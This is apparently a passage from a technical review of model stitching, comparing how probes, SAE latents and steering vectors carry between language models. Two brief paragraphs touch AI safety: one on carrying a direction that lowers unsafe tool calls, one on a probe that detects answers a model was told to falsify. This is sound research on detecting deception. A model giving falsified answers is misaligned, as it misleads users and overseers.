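The success of task-loss matching now looks less informative than it did in 2021. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. They repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test of matching a layer to the one at the same depth in another network, and added an easier test of matching a layer to itself within the same network.

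| Score | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss stitching, accuracy | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct stitching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19% | 18% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 100% | 100% | 13% | 8% |

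With task-loss stitching, a layer often appeared more similar to some other layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to maps that produce activations unlike any B normally has, but that still lead B's later layers to the right answer. This could happen in a classifier, because once A's late layers have computed the class, a trained map only has to encode it in a form that B's later layers can use. Across networks, projection-weighted CCA scored the same as always picking one layer, which would be right for one of the eight blocks in a ResNet-18 and one of the twelve in the transformer.

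*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes a related failure, in which the stitched network uses predictive cues that neither original network had learned to use. The paper proposes a variant of stitching that substantially reduces the problem.

Direct matching is better for carrying probes and steering vectors, because the rules for carrying them are valid only if b = Ta, which a good final score does not guarantee. Stitching can then be used to check the fitted map.

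Researchers have since extended stitching to less similar models. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) finds that large vision models trained on different data and with different objectives can be stitched reliably if the map is trained the right way. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) stitches models that predict the results of actions and measures how often a planner using the stitched model succeeds. This test is harder because the planner feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so small errors can build up.

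### Stitching language models

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) paired language models of different sizes from the same family. They used SVCCA to choose which layers to pair. Because the models have different widths, no invertible T exists, so they trained two affine maps by direct matching, one from the small model to the large one and one back. They added a penalty for when the two maps failed to undo each other. The table gives the loss on web text.

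| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Small to large and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 |

Stitching works best for the GPT-2 pair, where starting in the small model and finishing in the larger one gives almost exactly the small model's loss. For the other two pairs, the stitched model is worse than either original but still far better than guessing.

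The nearly perfect round trips in the last column show only that the two maps undo each other. Even a random map into a larger space has an inverse that recovers the original activations. The one-way results show whether the other model works with the mapped activations.

*Investigating Representation Universality* (2024) stitched language models of different sizes and families, and found that stitching worked reasonably well at middle layers but worse into later layers.

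### Carrying SAE latents and probes

An SAE latent contains both a probe (its encoder direction) and a steering vector (its decoder direction), so each direction needs its own transfer rule. To move an SAE from the small model to the large one, Chen and colleagues mapped the large model's activations into the small model's space, applied the SAE and mapped the reconstruction back. Because both maps are affine, the researchers could fold the first into the SAE's encoder and the second into its decoder.

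The carried SAEs were usable but much worse than the originals. The share of unexplained variance rose from 0.11 to 0.39 for GPT-2 and from 0.21 to 0.42 for Gemma, partly because a carried SAE can span only as many dimensions as the small model has. For the Pythia pair, training to high levels of explained variance took 30–50% less computation when it started from a carried SAE than when it started from scratch, even counting the computation used to fit the maps.

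Probes transferred better. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight classification tasks, then used the downward map to apply them to activations from Pythia-160M. Without retraining, the probes were about as accurate as ones trained on the larger model. Probes that used only a few transferred SAE latents did worse, especially on tasks about programming and human languages, but retraining them on the same latents recovered nearly all of the accuracy.

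### Carrying steering vectors

Steering results varied much more. Chen and colleagues built vectors that make Gemma-2 respond in another language, carried them in both directions and tested them on 163 English prompts. The table gives the share of responses in the target language, and its last row is the average over all 20 languages.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
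|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Average | 54% | 29% | 32% | 22% |

Carried vectors worked well for a few common European languages and hardly at all for many others. Chen and colleagues found that transfer improved with the frequency of the language in web text. The way they fitted the maps could explain this. They used least squares on mostly English text, where activations barely vary along the directions for Greek, so mapping those directions badly adds little to the error being minimized. They suggest that vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well for a similar reason, since the text used to fit the maps lacked the special tokens that structure a chat.

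In the French result for the 9B model, the carried vector worked far better than the model's own. This is better evidence that the model's own vector was poor than that the map was excellent, so a model's own vector isn't always a fair upper limit.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, report more uniform success with an affine map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, fitted on ten million tokens. On a set of multiple-choice tasks, they steered the 9B model with its own vector and with one mapped from the 2B model, then compared the model's preferences between two answers. The two sets of preferences were highly correlated on most tasks.

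There are two reasons for caution. Both sets of preferences start from the same unsteered model, so if some questions have a strong preferred answer without steering, the correlation would be high even if neither vector did anything. Correlating the changes from the unsteered preferences would avoid this. The paper also carries v to Tv + c, although the map's offset c should cancel. This adds c to every carried vector, so a steering vector of zero would become c.

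*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a least-squares map between the models' unembedding vectors, without running any text through the models. Each token has one unembedding vector in each model, and its dot product with the final activation gives that token's score as the next token. The map carried steering vectors from Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, and the carried vectors mostly had effects similar to the originals.

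By the rules above, this method shouldn't work in general. Unembedding vectors transform like probes because both take dot products with activations. A map fitted to unembedding vectors should therefore carry steering vectors correctly only if it is close to a rotation, possibly with uniform scaling. The method's success is indirect evidence that these models' activation spaces differ mainly by a rotation in the directions that matter for steering.

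### Which map carries labels best

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) compared several maps on the same task. They used up to 500,000 text sequences to align other models, including GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama models, to a Gemma-2-2B SAE whose latents already had labels.

In one test, they started with 454 Llama MLP units whose concepts they had verified. They collected text about each concept, recorded how it activated the labelled latents and used the map to rank Llama's units. The score is the average of 1 divided by the correct unit's rank, so a perfect score is 1. In another test, they steered Llama towards ten concepts at several layers at once. The score for this test is the increase in text about the concept, as a percentage of the largest possible increase.

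| Map | Finding the unit | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.015 | 1.6 |
| Linear regression | 0.03 | 7.2 |
| Covariance matrix | 0.16 | 36.1 |
| Cross-correlation matrix | 0.25 | 48.0 |
| Procrustes | 0.97 | 85.1 |

Procrustes performed best by a wide margin. Regression got worse at finding units as the fitting set grew beyond 10,000 sequences, so too little data doesn't explain its failure. A more likely cause is that many latents are correlated, so regression can give them large weights that cancel. Such weights may be a poor description of a unit's concept even when they predict activations well.

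Puri and colleagues used the whole cross-correlation matrix as a map and never paired individual units, so the cross-correlation row isn't a result for one-to-one matching. Procrustes also didn't give the best result in every case. At one middle layer of Llama, the cross-correlation matrix steered slightly better, scoring 40.8 against 37.2.

A linear map can also work between models of very different sizes. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) fitted one on harmless inputs, dropped its offset and used it to carry a direction from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to a 70-billion-parameter one. Subtracting that direction in the larger model lowered its rate of unsafe tool calls by 35 percentage points (12 to 39, depending on which model judged the responses).

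Even when a probe transfers between models, steering with the corresponding direction may not work. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained a probe to detect answers that a model had been told to falsify. To compare models, he described each activation by its similarities to a common set of inputs instead of by its coordinates. The probe detected false answers in two other model families with an average score of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing. But adding the corresponding direction during honest answers produced incoherent text instead of plausible falsehoods in all eight tests. The study is small, and many of the false answers came from the same role-play prompt, which the probe may have learned to recognise.

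### Why correlated units can have different effects

The correlation between two units depends on when they are active, but their effects depend on their outgoing weights as well. In the earlier network A, the unit h₁ has an outgoing weight of 2. Replacing it with two copies that have weights of 3 and −1 leaves the network's function unchanged. Both copies have a correlation of 1 with the original h₁, but ablating them has very different effects:

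| Input (x₁, x₂) | Ablating h₁ in A | Ablating the copy with weight 3 | Ablating the copy with weight −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | −8 | −12 | +4 |
| (1, 2) | −6 | −9 | +3 |
| (2, 0) | −4 | −6 | +2 |

Someone who relied on correlation could switch off the second copy, expecting to lower the output, and raise it instead.

Whole layers can also have similar representations without similar functions, and the reverse, as Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) showed for linear networks with two layers of weights in *Not all solutions are created equal*. Representation and function vary much less independently in networks whose output is robust to noise in the weights. If training favours such networks, correlation may be a better guide to function in practice than the worst cases suggest.

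Even within one trained network, strong activity can be a misleading sign of a feature's effect. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that in the late layers of a vision transformer, the features most active for a class can work against predicting that class.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests how well matching predicts causal effects by comparing SAE latents with 22 known features, using one good SAE and one deliberately poor one. Latents with higher cosine similarity to their matched features tended to have more specific effects when ablated, with a correlation of 0.66 between cosine similarity and the logarithm of specificity. But 17 of the poor SAE's 22 matched latents never became active when their feature appeared alone, so ablating them did nothing. One of these had passed the usual test for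 a successful match, which shows that a latent can point in the right direction without responding to the right inputs.

### Matched ablations

A matched ablation tests causal role directly by switching off both units in a pair and comparing what happens. The networks' outputs need no alignment, since both assign scores to the same classes or tokens. A careful version has five steps:

1. Choose the pairs by correlation on one set of inputs and use a different set for the rest of the test.
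2. Set the unit in A to its average activation and record the change in every output score on every input.
3. Do the same for its partner in B.
4. Compare the two sets of changes by correlation, sign and size. In the table above, the effects of both copies correlate perfectly with those of h₁, apart from the sign, but one is 1.5 times as large and the other half as large.
5. Repeat the comparison with other units in B that are about as active and have outgoing weights of similar size. Many ablations simply make a network less confident, so unrelated units can have similar effects.

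If B has several copies of a unit, ablating the partner may have only a small effect even when the partner has a role, because the other copies may make up for it. Semi-matching can help to find the whole group, and ablating that group distinguishes this case from one where the unit has no role.

She can also apply the carried ablation T(I − eⱼeⱼᵀ)T⁻¹ in B. If it reproduces the effect seen in A but ablating the partner doesn't, B probably performs the same function with several units. If neither reproduces it, either B does something different or the map is poor, and stitching can help tell which. The carried ablation can push B's activations outside their normal range, for example by making them negative after a ReLU, so she should compare its effect with that of random changes of the same size.

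Nandan and colleagues switched off GPT-2's universal units as a group instead of comparing a unit with its partner, so their ablations don't settle this.

Chen and colleagues did a case study of one SAE latent. When this latent is active in GPT-2 small, a later attention head attends more to the first token, which in effect switches the head off. When they removed the latent's contribution from that head's input only, the head attended less to the first token. After carrying the latent to GPT-2 medium, they found a head there that responded in the same way. But the latent had the opposite effect elsewhere in the larger model, so its role transferred only partly.
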